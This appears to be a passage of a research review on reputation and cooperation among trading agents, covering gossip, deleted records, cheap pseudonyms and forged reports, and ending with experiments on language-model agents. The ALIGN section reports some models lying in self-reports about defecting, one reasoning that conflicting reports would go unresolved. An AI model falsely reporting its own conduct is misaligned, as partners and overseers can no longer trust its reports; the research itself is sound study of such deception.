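Even with consistent standing, the population's average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. When all agents used it, cooperation still fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%, even if every agent saw every action.

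Hilbe and colleagues also calculated what happens after a single disagreement, when one agent wrongly regards one other as bad and nobody makes any further mistakes. A group of 50 using stern judging returns to full agreement with probability 98%, after about 175 donations. In the remaining 2% of cases, the agent that made the mistake ends up regarding everyone else as bad, and everyone else regards it as bad. At the error rates in the simulations, however, observers would make nearly 400 new mistakes in the time recovery takes.

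*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) replaces the two reputations, good and bad, with a continuous scale, and traces the speed of recovery to how a rule rates a good agent that cooperates with a bad one. The slower rules in Hilbe and colleagues' analysis all count this cooperation as bad. Under these rules, if only one observer considers an agent bad, that observer also comes to consider everyone who helps it bad.

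The damage comes mostly from disagreement, since the same rules tolerate errors well when everyone sees the same reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies which rules are stable when reputations are public and errors occur. According to a formula that Kim and Murase quote from this paper, stern judging needs a benefit at least 1.11 times the cost to be stable when there is a 5% chance of assigning the wrong reputation. With private opinions and the same error rate, stern judging disappeared even though the benefit was five times the cost. Kim and Murase add that if opinions become completely independent, no rule of this kind can keep cooperation stable in a population where everyone uses it.

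A platform that publishes one reputation for each agent avoids these problems, even if some reputations are wrong. Without such a platform, agents need another way to bring their opinions closer together.

### Looking twice and forgiving once

One way to handle disagreement among observers is to judge a partner on more than one action. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024), each observer looks at several of an agent's past actions, judges each one good or bad, and regards the agent as good if enough of them are. The simplest version that works is "look twice, forgive once", in which the observer looks at two actions and condemns the agent only if both seem bad.

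The earlier calculation for stern judging shows why this helps. If 2% of opinions are bad, a single action looks bad to an observer in 3.9% of cases, but two independent actions both look bad in only 0.15%, so disagreement shrinks instead of doubling. Even if a population starts with random reputations, the share of bad ones drops from 50% to 25%, then 14%, 6% and 1%, provided everyone uses the rule and makes no new errors.

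Michel-Mata and colleagues had agents that looked at two of another agent's actions and forgave one bad one compete with unconditional cooperators and defectors. The benefit was again five times the cost, and agents made errors in 2% of actions and 2% of judgments. Once the rule was common, a few unconditional cooperators or defectors could not displace it, and over 99.8% of interactions were cooperative. Both results held under stern judging and under the simplest first-order rule, which counts every defection as bad. Under the first-order rule, tolerance solves the scoring dilemma because an agent can refuse to help a cheat once without losing its good reputation.

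Checking two actions without forgiving any gave worse results than checking one, because the more actions an observer checks, the more likely it is to find one that looks bad. Tolerance is therefore essential to the remedy, and it works best when cheats are rare. A few agents that check two actions and forgive one that looks bad cannot take over a population made up mainly of defectors using private stern judging, because some defectors still get good reputations by chance.

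Tolerance also encourages occasional cheating, as it did with Heller and Mohlin's sampled records. If agents in the running example judge two actions by the first-order rule, an agent that defects at random in a quarter of its meetings averages 2.125 points a round, compared with 2 for an agent that always cooperates. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that a mixture of tolerant and strict agents can resist such agents. Heller and Mohlin reached a similar mixture in a different way.

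When the required share of good actions was fixed at one half and the number of observations could vary, agents in these simulations mostly settled on observing two actions, even though observing more did not directly reduce their payoffs. An agent that observes more actions judges more accurately, but it also forgives more often, and agents that observe fewer can exploit this by occasionally defecting on it. The remedy also works when agents in the same population use different norms of judgement, which matters for markets in which agents run on different models.

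### Gossip

Agents can also reach agreement by talking to one another. Earlier theory had mostly treated private opinions and complete agreement as two separate cases. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) models the steps between them. Agents either exchange opinions with randomly chosen peers or consult a single source, depending on the version of the model. The longer peers gossip, the closer the population comes to consensus.

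The amount of gossip needed to stop disagreement from growing depends on the rule. For stern judging, the doubling of disagreement described above gives a rough estimate. Suppose gossip gives an agent and its observer the same opinion of a partner in some share of cases and leaves their opinions independent in the rest. Disagreement stops growing only if that share is above one half.

Consensus can still be wrong. Suppose nine of ten agents regard C as good and one regards it as bad. If agents keep copying the opinion of a random other agent, they will eventually all agree, with a one in ten chance of agreeing that C is bad. That outcome is worse for C than a lasting split, but it may be better for the stability of cooperation, since everyone will then accept refusals to help C as justified.

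Gossip can also distort opinions in one direction. Honest agents lose their good reputations if listeners tend to hear good reports as bad ones. If listeners tend to hear bad reports as good ones, honest agents recover faster from false marks, but so do cheats. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that bias can help or hinder cooperation, depending on its direction and strength. Their peer model lets anyone gossip with anyone, so they leave open what happens when agents gossip mainly within separate groups, which could each reach a different consensus.

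### When reporting is voluntary or costly

Both remedies assume that someone sees what happens. In many trades only the two parties do, so the record depends on whether one of them reports it. Kamei and Nesterov (2024), in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, tested this with 360 students at the University of York.

Participants played in groups of eight and met a random member of their group each round, with a continuation probability of 0.95. Each player earned 25 points for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. On the common scale, g and l were both one third. After each round, participants could report what their partner had done. The reports were always true. Reporting was either free or cost 1 point, and reports went either to the partner's next partner only or to all the partner's later partners. A control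 group could not report.

The table shows how often participants reported and the researchers' estimate of how many based their choices mainly on their partner's reported conduct.

| Who sees the report | Cost | Reports per opportunity | Reports by cooperators of partners that defected | Participants guided mainly by reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next partner | Free | 72% | 76% | 3% |
| Next partner | 1 point | 21% | 39% | 5% |
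| All later partners | Free | 78% | 79% | 49% |
| All later partners | 1 point | 28% | 56% | 31% |

A cost of 1 point, worth less than a penny, stopped most reports. When only the next partner could see reports, participants cooperated 50% of the time if reporting was free, compared with 35% in the control group, which had no reporting. If reporting cost a point, cooperation was not significantly higher than in the control group.

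A permanent public record made up for much of this. Free reports to all later partners raised cooperation to 58%. When those reports cost 1 point, participants cooperated less at first but reached a similar level over successive games, even though they reported only 28% of the time. Reports accumulated, so most participants eventually had some history that a new partner could check.

The detection-rate condition helps explain the difference. The chance that a defection on a cooperator reaches the record deters cheating, and cooperators reported such defections much more often than the overall rate suggests. With costly reports and a public record, the rate was 56%. Cheating gained 5 points, while losing one partner's cooperation meant losing 20. If the victim filed a report 39% of the time, only the next partner saw it, and that partner was certain to refuse, the expected loss was 0.39 ×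 0.95 × 20, or about 7.4 points. Cheating therefore gained more than it lost unless at least two thirds of the partners that saw a bad report acted on it. With a public record, the same report could reach 19 later partners on average, so only a small share of them had to act on it.

These gaps were not random, because people were more willing to pay to report bad conduct than good. When reporting to the public record cost money, cooperators reported 56% of partners that defected but only 39% of those that cooperated. At those rates, if an agent cooperates with nine out of ten cooperators, only about 86% of their reports on it will show cooperation. A reader that doesn't correct for this bias will judge the agent too harshly. The bias accounts for a larger share of an agent's recorded defections when the agent rarely defects.

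In a later experiment from *Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation*, Nesterov (2023) replaced the factual reports with participants' own ratings or written reviews, which cost something to leave and stayed on the record. Both raised cooperation above the baseline, and written reviews raised it significantly more than ratings alone. One possible reason is that a review, unlike a rating, can explain why someone defected.

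## Deleted entries and fresh identities

Suppose seller A fails to deliver, buyer B reports it, and A then offers B a refund to withdraw the report. If B accepts, the next buyer finds nothing against A. A platform that loses some reports by accident can still deter A, because A cannot know which of its defections will go unrecorded. But an agent that can remove its own bad entries doesn't risk having a defection stay on its record.

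Pei cites research by Tadelis showing that sellers' bribes and harassment of unhappy buyers have significantly biased online ratings.

### Records that an agent can edit

In Pei's model of a very large market, agents meet a new random partner every round. After each meeting, an agent can erase any entries from its own record but, in the version relevant here, cannot add any. Its next partner sees only the remaining entries, not how long the agent has been in the market, how many meetings it has had, or what it erased. Pei says Yelp works roughly this way, since it shows how many ratings a restaurant has but not how many people ate there, and few readers check the date of every rating.

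If agents can erase entries from their records, other agents cannot punish them. After any meeting, an agent can delete the new entry and face its next partner with the same record as before, so its prospects never get worse. Other agents can then motivate it to cooperate only by promising better treatment later, and there is a limit to how much better its treatment can get.

In the running example, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 point now. With δ = 0.8, its expected average payoff per round must rise by at least 0.25 to make up for that. This average is at least 1, which the agent can guarantee by always defecting, and at most 3, the highest payoff in the game. That allows eight rises of 0.25, so the agent can be expected to cooperate at most eight times in its life. Once the average can't rise any further, the agent defects in every meeting and erases the entries.

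The limit of about eight is much more restrictive for an agent that stays for many rounds than for one that expects to stay five. δ can combine the chance that an agent stays for another round with its patience, meaning how much it values a point next round compared with a point now. If an agent's patience is 0.8 and it stays for 1,000 rounds on average, the limit is still about eight, so it cooperates in less than 1% of its meetings. Pei's main theorem is that, at any fixed level of patience short of perfect, agents that stay long enough defect almost always, in every equilibrium. The theorem also covers records that show both agents' actions, which support nearly full cooperation when nobody can alter them.

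The theorem may apply less to software agents than it seems to. An agent that makes hundreds of trades a day presumably values the next trade almost as much as the current one, so its stay would have to be extremely long before the limit mattered. Pei's second result, which covers such cases, is that erasure keeps the average rate of cooperation below a fixed ceiling (86% in the running example), no matter how patient agents are or how long they stay.

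### Why the condition on g and l reverses

With first-order records that nobody can alter, stable cooperation generally requires g to be below l, and GrimK needs the stricter condition g < l/(1 + l). When agents can erase entries from such records, Pei finds instead that some cooperation is possible if and only if g is above l.

This is because erasure changes who has the best records. An agent with the best possible record cannot improve it, so it defects on everyone. Others must cooperate with it more often than with agents that have worse records, or no one would want to earn such a record. An agent that cooperates loses l if its partner defects and gives up a gain of g if its partner cooperates. If l is at least as large as g, any agent willing to cooperate with these defectors is also willing to cooperate with everyone else. The best record then brings no better treatment, and cooperation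 breaks down. Without erasure, defectors have the worst records, and agents must be willing to defect on them while cooperating with others, which is easier when g is below l.

For games with g above l, Pei describes an equilibrium in which players are either juniors, who have never cooperated, or seniors, who have cooperated at least once. Seniors defect on everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with one another.

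Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet this condition, since g is 1 and l is 0.5. If agents stay with probability 0.8 and are otherwise perfectly patient, Pei's conditions imply that about 23% of agents are juniors, and that juniors cooperate with one another 34% of the time. A junior gains about 1.34 points from becoming a senior. It gives up only 1 point when it cooperates with a senior, so it cooperates. When it cooperates with another junior, it gives up 2 points if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, or 1.34 on average, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

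Under this arrangement, each agent cooperates at most once in its life, and agents cooperate in only about 19% of their meetings. They average 1.6 points a round, compared with 1 if everyone defected and 3 if everyone cooperated. If agents stayed 100 rounds on average, only about 1% would be juniors. Seniors would then meet anyone who cooperated with them so rarely that only almost perfectly patient agents would find it worthwhile to become seniors.

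In the running example, g equals l. Some cooperation is possible there, but Pei shows that it breaks down when agents' payoffs differ slightly in ways they cannot see in one another. The same result could help customers when sellers try to fix prices. The two competing sellers from earlier have a g of 0.5 and an l of 1.5, so a list of past quotes can help them keep prices high only if they cannot delete quotes.

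### When a gap gives the agent away

Suppose agent A cooperated in eight of its ten meetings and defected in the other two. If it deletes the two defections, its record contains only the eight meetings in which it cooperated.

A reader that knows A had ten meetings should treat the two missing entries as defections, because A would have kept them if they had shown cooperation. A therefore gains nothing by deleting them. Economists call this reasoning unravelling, and Pei traces it to 1981 work by Grossman and Milgrom. It fails when the reader doesn't know how many meetings A had. A's record then looks exactly like that of an honest agent that has had eight meetings, so a reader that distrusted A would have to distrust the honest agent too.

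Real platforms may fall between these cases, because readers may know how many entries are missing but not why. Suppose agents defect in 5% of their meetings and always delete the entries that show it, while entries for cooperation sometimes disappear by accident. The table shows how strongly a gap suggests defection, and how many honest agents would have a record like A's.

| Chance that an entry for cooperation is lost by accident | Chance that a missing entry hides a defection | Agents that always cooperate but lack two or more of ten entries |
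|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 84% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 34% | 26% |
| 25% | 17% | 76% |

In the running example, accidental gaps matter little on their own, but they do more harm when agents can also delete entries. Readers that ignore gaps let cheats delete their defections safely, while readers that treat every gap as a defection will punish many honest agents if a platform loses even a tenth of its entries for cooperation.

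A platform can avoid this dilemma by making deletions visible and keeping accidental losses rare. Pei's theorem no longer holds if records show how many entries are missing or exactly when each remaining entry was made. An agent that deletes an entry then leaves a visible gap, and others can punish it. Dates are weaker evidence than a count when trade is irregular, because a seller with no entry for Tuesday may have had no customers that day. If each agent's trades were numbered in order, a missing number would reveal a missing entry.

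Hiding old entries can help too, if the platform hides them by age. Pei suggests showing only recent ratings, such as those from the last six months. Good entries then expire, and an agent has to keep cooperating to replace them. Showing only the last 50 entries, whatever their age, does not have this effect, because an agent with 50 good entries can erase every new one and keep the same good record indefinitely.

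### New names and the cost to newcomers

An agent that takes a new name effectively deletes its whole record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a prisoner's dilemma with the same g and l as the running example. In their model, a public history lists every past meeting under the names the agents used at the time, so readers can recognise justified defection. But readers cannot tell a new arrival from an old agent with a new name.

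If names are permanent, agents can keep everyone cooperating by trusting newcomers and defecting for one round on anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But if agents can easily change names, a cheat can take a new one after every defection and be trusted as a newcomer each time.

One response is for all agents to defect forever after any defection. A cheat cannot escape this by changing its name, because the punishment falls on everyone. But, as with contagion, one mistake or one malicious agent would end all cooperation. A more robust response is to make newcomers "pay their dues": established agents defect on them, and newcomers cooperate anyway to earn a good record.

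Suppose dues last one round in the running example. A fifth of agents are newcomers at any time. A newcomer gets 0 from an established agent and 2 from another newcomer. An established agent gets 2 from another established agent and 3 from a newcomer. The table assumes that cheats are rare and take a new name every round.

| | First round | Each later round | Expected lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|
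| Honest agent, newcomers trusted | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Cheat, newcomers trusted | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Honest agent, newcomers pay dues | 0.4 | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| Cheat, newcomers pay dues | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7 |

Dues also deter an established agent from cheating just once. It would gain 1 point but then have to start again and get 0.4 instead of 2.2 in the next round, an expected loss of 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44.

Each honest agent loses 1.6 points in its first round and can expect to recover only half of that later from other newcomers. Established agents could reduce this loss by defecting on only about 70% of newcomers. That rate is just enough to deter cheating, and it raises an honest agent's total to about 9.4. But Friedman and Resnick prove that some loss is unavoidable. In a large market with free names and occasional mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers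 pay dues.

Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, reached a similar conclusion from a model in which successful strategies spread. Some agents helped partners with good records and helped strangers with a fixed probability. The others never helped and kept changing their names. The helpful agents could win only if they helped strangers less than half the time, and this caution continued to lower their payoffs after the cheaters died out.

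Charging for names is an alternative. According to Feldman and Chuang's formula for tit-for-tat, a fee above 1.25 points per name would stop cheats from changing names every round in the running example. The same figure applies with shared records if agents trust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick point out that fees exclude agents that expect to earn little from the market. They also propose giving each person a single pseudonym per market. An issuer would guarantee that nobody gets a second one, and encryption would keep the pseudonym separate from the person's real name. Honest newcomers would then avoid both fees and bad treatment, but everyone would have to rely on the issuer to tell people apart.

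### Why restarting is easier for software agents

A human trader who starts again under a new name may have to open new accounts and get past identity checks. The owner of a software agent can copy the program, with its instructions and anything it has learned, to a new identity and leave only the record behind. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that identities are essentially free in open networks where an identity is just a cryptographic key.

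Such systems already exist for AI agents. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries where agents register identities and leave feedback about one another. According to *AgentValve* (2026), the registries have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, and anyone can register an agent.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a problem that the prisoner's dilemma, with its fixed payoffs, leaves out. A good reputation attracts larger orders, which give the agent more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. Suppose an established seller earns 1 point a round and would need two rounds without income to rebuild its reputation under a new name. Restarting lowers its expected later earnings by 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 points. If its reputation brings in an order from which it can steal 3 points instead of earning 1, cheating gains it 2 points immediately,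 which is more than it loses by restarting. If it could never restart, it would lose 4 points of later earnings and would do better to stay honest.

An agent that restarts under a new name must regain customers' trust, and the time this takes can be a much greater burden than the price of the name. Gatta and colleagues also distinguish how good an agent's reputation is from how much evidence supports it. Customers that require a long history before placing large orders make restarting harder, but they also hold back honest new agents.

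Honest owners may also create new agents often, for example one for each errand. Such an agent leaves before it can recover its dues. Short stays also make dues less effective, since an agent that expects to leave soon gives less weight to its next round. With the payoffs of the running example, one round of dues does not deter cheating if δ is below about 0.62.

Attaching records to owners instead of agents would address both problems, since a new agent would start with its owner's reputation, good or bad. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses ways to link agents to their users and notes that this raises privacy concerns. Another problem is that an owner can run many identities at once and have them vouch for one another.

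It is unclear whether language-model agents would make newcomers earn cooperation without instructions to do so, because the models in CoopEval may have trusted partners with no history more than partners that had just cooperated.

### Deleting a language model's record of defections

Deleting entries helps an agent only if it changes how partners behave. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when the record of an opponent's defections disappears. GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash each played 20 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs against a program that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers removed the opponent's defections from the history, cut the history to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged as a control.

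| Change to the history | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.4 |
| Defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.1 |
| Last three rounds only | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.4 |
| Last seven rounds only | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.0 |

In the study by Monoli and colleagues, cooperation fell by 5.4 points in the control group, where nobody deleted anything, and by 5.1 points when evidence of defection was erased. Deletion therefore made no visible difference, which contradicts their conclusion that it deepens the collapse of cooperation.

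Much of the fall probably comes from how the researchers divided the rounds. The "before" period includes the first round, in which nearly every agent that could see the history cooperated because it had not yet met a defection. Without that round, those agents' earlier cooperation rate would be about 10.4% instead of 16.8%, only slightly above their rate of about 9.2% after the deletion point.

The overall averages also mix two groups of agents. Half never saw any history, so the researchers had nothing to delete for them.

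| | Control | Defections removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that saw the history | −10.0 | −4.2 |
| Agents that never saw it | −0.7 | −6.0 |

The differences between the deletion and control groups could easily be chance. Among agents that saw the history, cooperation fell less after deletion than in the control group, as it might if deletion helped the defector. The gap was almost as large, in the opposite direction, among agents that deletion could not have affected. Each figure comes from only 24 matches, so a gap of five or six points in the last six rounds amounts to about eight decisions.

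Monoli and colleagues also argue that agents become locked into defection by their own earlier reasoning. Some agents wrote reflections after each round, and these stayed in their prompts after the researchers altered the history, so an agent might still read its own note that the opponent always defects. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 among those that did not. The explanation is plausible, but a similar difference appeared in the control group (7.8 against 2.9), so the result is not evidence about how agents respond to deletion. The retained reflections do point to a practical limit, since deleting an entry from a shared record leaves any copies in other agents' notes.

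The experiment is a weak test of whether deletion restores trust because the opponent was a program that always defects. Defecting against it is the best action in every round, whatever the history shows. Agents would also have seen a new defection within a round unless the researchers deleted each one as it happened. Because the opponent only defected, removing every defection left its record empty, which an agent that knew it was in round 15 might have found suspicious.

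The experiment also used a fixed opponent, whereas a cheat that deletes entries usually hopes to win over someone new. A closer test would give a model two unfamiliar partners, each with eight good entries. One would be an honest agent that has had eight meetings, and the other a cheat that has had ten and deleted the entries for its two defections. If the model cannot see the number of meetings, it has no basis for treating the partners differently. Showing it the number would reveal whether it treats the missing entries as a sign of guilt.

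## Forged records: false accusations, false praise and false self-reports

An agent that cannot delete a bad entry from its record may still be able to add false ones that contradict or outweigh it. False entries can also ruin the reputation of a partner that has always cooperated, whereas an agent that deletes entries changes only its own record.

### Who writes the false entry

Suppose A and B have just traded, and each can write an entry about the meeting.

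| Forgery | Who writes it | What it states | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation | B | A defected, when A cooperated | B, if A is a rival or pays to avoid it |
| False praise | B | A cooperated, when A defected | A, and B if A pays for it |
| False self-report | A | A cooperated, when A defected | A |

False accusations raise the false-mark rate p, since some acts of cooperation are recorded as defections. False praise lowers the detection rate q, because the victim's report is often the only evidence of a defection.

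A false self-report also lowers q, but only if readers believe it over the victim's report. Suppose A cheats B, B reports it, and A writes that it cooperated. Readers see two contradictory entries, just as they would if A were honest and denying a false accusation. If readers side with the accused, every cheat will deny cheating and q will fall to zero, but if they side with the accuser, they will accept every false accusation. Since cheats and honest agents both deny accusations, readers can't use a denial to tell them apart and do best to ignore it unless other evidence supports it.

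Accurate records of both agents' actions can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, under a rule that counts defecting as bad unless the partner also defected. But if each agent reports only what its partner did, A can cheat B and then falsely report that B defected. B truthfully reports that A defected, so the record shows mutual defection and A avoids a bad mark without anyone praising it.

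### How much forgery cooperation can survive

When missing entries were the only problem, cheating in the running example stopped being worthwhile once a quarter of defections were recorded. That calculation assumed that honest agents never get marks. Now suppose each honest agent gets one with probability p in each round. As before, agents permanently shun a marked partner and excuse justified defection.

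Take an agent in good standing whose partners are all in good standing too. On the common scale it gets 1 now, and it reaches the next round with its record intact with probability δ(1 − p). Its expected total is therefore

V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)) = 1/(1 − δ + δp).

If it cheats once, it gains g and its chance of a mark rises from p to q. A mark costs it everything it would have earned from the next round on, so the expected loss is δ(q − p)V. Cooperation pays if that is at least g, or

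δ(q − p) ≥ g(1 − δ + δp).

False marks weaken deterrence in two ways. Cheating adds less to the risk of a mark when honest agents can be marked too, and an agent that will probably lose its good standing anyway has less reason to protect it. In the running example, the condition becomes q ≥ 0.25 + 2p.

The assumption about partners is generous, because they receive false marks too. At p = 10%, only 71% of honest agents are in good standing at any time, and an agent with a good record gains nothing from the other 29%. The last column of the table accounts for this.

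| False-mark rate p | Detection rate needed if all partners are in good standing | Honest agents actually in good standing | Detection rate needed if partners get false marks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 5% | 35% | 83% | 41% |
| 10% | 45% | 71% | 59% |
| 15% | 55% | 63% | 79% |
| 20% | 65% | 56% | None is high enough |
| 37.5% | 100% | 40% | None is high enough |

Above 37.5%, cheating pays even if every real defection reaches the record. With the more realistic assumption, that limit is just under 20%.

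The simpler condition also shows how the two kinds of false report compare. Suppose a share f of agents always report a defection, a share h always report cooperation, and everyone else tells the truth. Then p = f and q = 1 − h, and cooperation pays in the running example if

h + 2f ≤ 0.75.

One false accuser does as much damage as two false praisers. In other games, a false accuser does 1 + g times as much damage as a false praiser, where g measures the temptation to cheat, so false accusations do relatively more damage when cheating is more tempting.

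Long stays make up for missing entries but do much less against false ones. For agents that stay 50 rounds on average, a detection rate q of about 2% is enough when p is zero, but the simpler condition requires about 22% when p is 10%. However long agents stay, q must be at least (1 + g) times p. False marks on partners make matters worse, because under permanent punishment only 17% of these long-lived honest agents would be in good standing. A market with any steady flow of false accusations therefore needs some tolerance.

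### Accusations against a fixed threshold

Suppose 5% of partners always accuse falsely, and agents shun a partner only after K recorded defections. The table shows what happens to agents that always cooperate.

| Meetings so far | Honest agents that have reached K = 3 | Honest agents that have reached K = 5 | Threshold that keeps 95% of them in good standing | Real defections that threshold permits |
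|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 88% | 56% | 10 | 9 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 97% | 16 | 15 |

At 40 meetings, K = 5 looks like a reasonable compromise, although it lets a cheat defect four times without punishment. But honest agents eventually reach any fixed count, and almost all of them reach 5 by their 200th meeting.

Random errors would produce the same table, but a forger can choose its target. A rival that controls five identities can push an honest competitor to K = 5 after each identity has met that competitor just once.

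Judging agents by their rate of defection instead of their number of defections protects honest ones for longer, but false reports of cooperation can lower the rate. If an agent has defected in 5 of its 20 real meetings, its rate is 25%. If friendly identities then report 30 invented meetings in which it cooperated, the rate falls to 10%, while the number of defections stays at 5. Counting defections in only the last 50 entries is more vulnerable to false praise than using the rate, because 50 invented meetings would displace every real defection.

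So a designer has a reason to use rates if the main worry is false accusers, and counts if it is collusion. I doubt either rule is safe on its own where agents can easily create new identities.

### Why would anyone tell the truth?

In most of these models, an agent gains nothing by reporting honestly. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* relies on this in its proof that public gossip can sustain cooperation in a donation game. An agent's future in that game depends only on what others report about it, so its own messages never affect its payoff. Since it gains nothing by lying either, the proof can assume that it tells the truth, but even the slightest outside interest could lead it to lie.

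The strategy in that proof also faces the scoring dilemma, because a donor that refuses to help a marked recipient is truthfully reported as having defected. The argument can be repaired if readers ignore reports from marked agents. This also stops a known cheat from retaliating, but it means that readers ignore a falsely accused agent's complaints about partners that then cheat it.

The risk of retaliation is one reason an agent may not report truthfully. In the running example, an agent loses 4 points when it receives a mark. If B thinks there is even a 1% chance that A will answer a true report with a false one, B can expect to lose 0.04 points by reporting and to gain nothing.

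In a market of 101 agents, B also has a slight reason not to accuse an honest agent. If A gets a mark, A and B will both defect if they meet again, so B loses another 0.04 points on average. But if A is a rival and driving it out wins B a single extra sale worth 1 point, B gains 25 times what it loses.

Collusion between a cheater and its victim destroys deterrence only if the victim accepts a small bribe. Suppose A has cheated B and offers to pay B for a good report. The report is worth 4 points to A, and B loses nothing by giving it, so they can agree on any bribe between 0 and 4 points. But A gained only 1 point by cheating. If B insists on more than that, A ends up worse off than if it had cooperated, and the bribe works like a fine.

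This changes if B can also accuse falsely. B can then demand the same payment from a partner that cooperated, since that partner would also lose 4 points from the mark. If A expects to pay 2 points whatever it does, the payment no longer gives it a reason to cooperate.

### Models in which liars can spread

Researchers have modelled lying in indirect reciprocity since at least 2004, when Nakamaru and Kawata published *Evolution of rumors that discriminate lying defectors*. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (2013), McNally and Jackson argue that conditional cooperation itself favours liars. When agents cooperate only with partners that seem to have behaved well, a cheat gains by misrepresenting its past because it is then harder to detect.

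*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) extends an existing model in which 100 agents hold private opinions and use gossip to keep them consistent with one another's. An agent asks another about a third and adopts whatever it hears. In the original model, gossipers made only honest mistakes. The paper adds agents that always report a good reputation, agents that always report a bad one, and agents that report the opposite of the truth. Successful strategies spread, both for acting and for gossiping.

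At the start, 80% of agents were honest and 80% cooperated with good partners, or 90% in a second set of runs. The table shows in how many of 1,700 runs the cooperation rate was still above 5% after 10,000 generations. (Shunning is a rule under which any action towards a bad partner counts as bad.)

| Rule for judging | 80% honest and cooperative at the start | 90% honest and cooperative at the start |
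|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 96 | 107 |
| Shunning | 89 | 105 |
| Scoring | 2 | 2 |
| Stern judging | 0 | 0 |

Cooperation therefore disappeared in at least 93% of runs under every rule. Honest agents and liars got the same payoff from their gossip, so the mix of the two drifted at random until reputations were too unreliable to guide anyone's choices. In models of this kind, defectors take over once agents get more than (1 − c/b)/2 of reputations wrong, which is 25% with the payoffs of the running example.

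How far this applies to software agents depends on how listeners judge reports. In the simulation, listeners believe every gossiper equally and never check a report against their own experience or the gossiper's past reliability. An agent that made these checks could discount liars' reports, but it would have to meet enough partners itself to identify the liars.

### ALIGN: language models that gossip in public

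Language models can read several reports and weigh them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tests them with a system called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network). In each round, a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 5. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor, choosing a tone from praise to harsh criticism. All messages stay on a permanent log. The prompts tell every agent to maximize its own payoff over an indefinite future and do not require messages to be true.

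The main experiment ran for 36 rounds with nine agents, all using the same model. No pair met twice. In another test, donors could also post a report on their own action. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip | Cooperation with gossip and self-reports | Self-reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
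| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Gossip raised average cooperation from about 6% to 86%. The models were older, and each agent made only four decisions as a donor in a run, but the effect is far too large to be chance. Public reviews also raised the average share of high-quality goods from about 20% to 68% in a small market with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers could save money by supplying poor goods.

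Some of the gossip was false. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected. Qwen3-235B announced that a donor had defected when it had cooperated, and urged others to withhold help from it. With gossip, these two models had the lowest cooperation rates of the eight, so the false messages may have done some harm. The researchers still describe ALIGN as robust to untruthful gossip, because cooperation was high anyway.

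False accusations also seem to have been rare. About 98% of chat models' messages about cooperators were praise, as were over 99% of reasoning models' messages, so the false accusation rate p was probably no higher than about 2%. Misplaced praise was more common in a prisoner's dilemma version of the test, in which one agent always defected. Chat models praised that agent 36% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 in chat mode cooperated with it 100% of the time, compared with 68% among agents running the same model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 50% and 23%. Reasoning models criticized the defector in 92% of their messages and mostly refused to cooperate with it.

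The self-report test is more revealing because a donor that defects has an obvious motive to deny it. The researchers conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models. It did for five of the eight, but cooperation collapsed among the other three, and average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%. Llama 4 Maverick's figures are consistent with it defecting in 85% of rounds and claiming every time that it had cooperated. Qwen3-235B never cooperated and lied about nearly two thirds of its defections. In one explanation, it reasoned that the recipient's report would contradict its own and that later agents might not know which to believe.

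Lying may have caused only part of the collapse, because self-reports also made the prompts longer and gave agents something new to reason about. The researchers report no comparison in which donors had to tell the truth. Still, Qwen3-235B gave the explanation that theory would predict from an agent that expects readers to take denials seriously.

### COOPER: learning agents with strategic gossip

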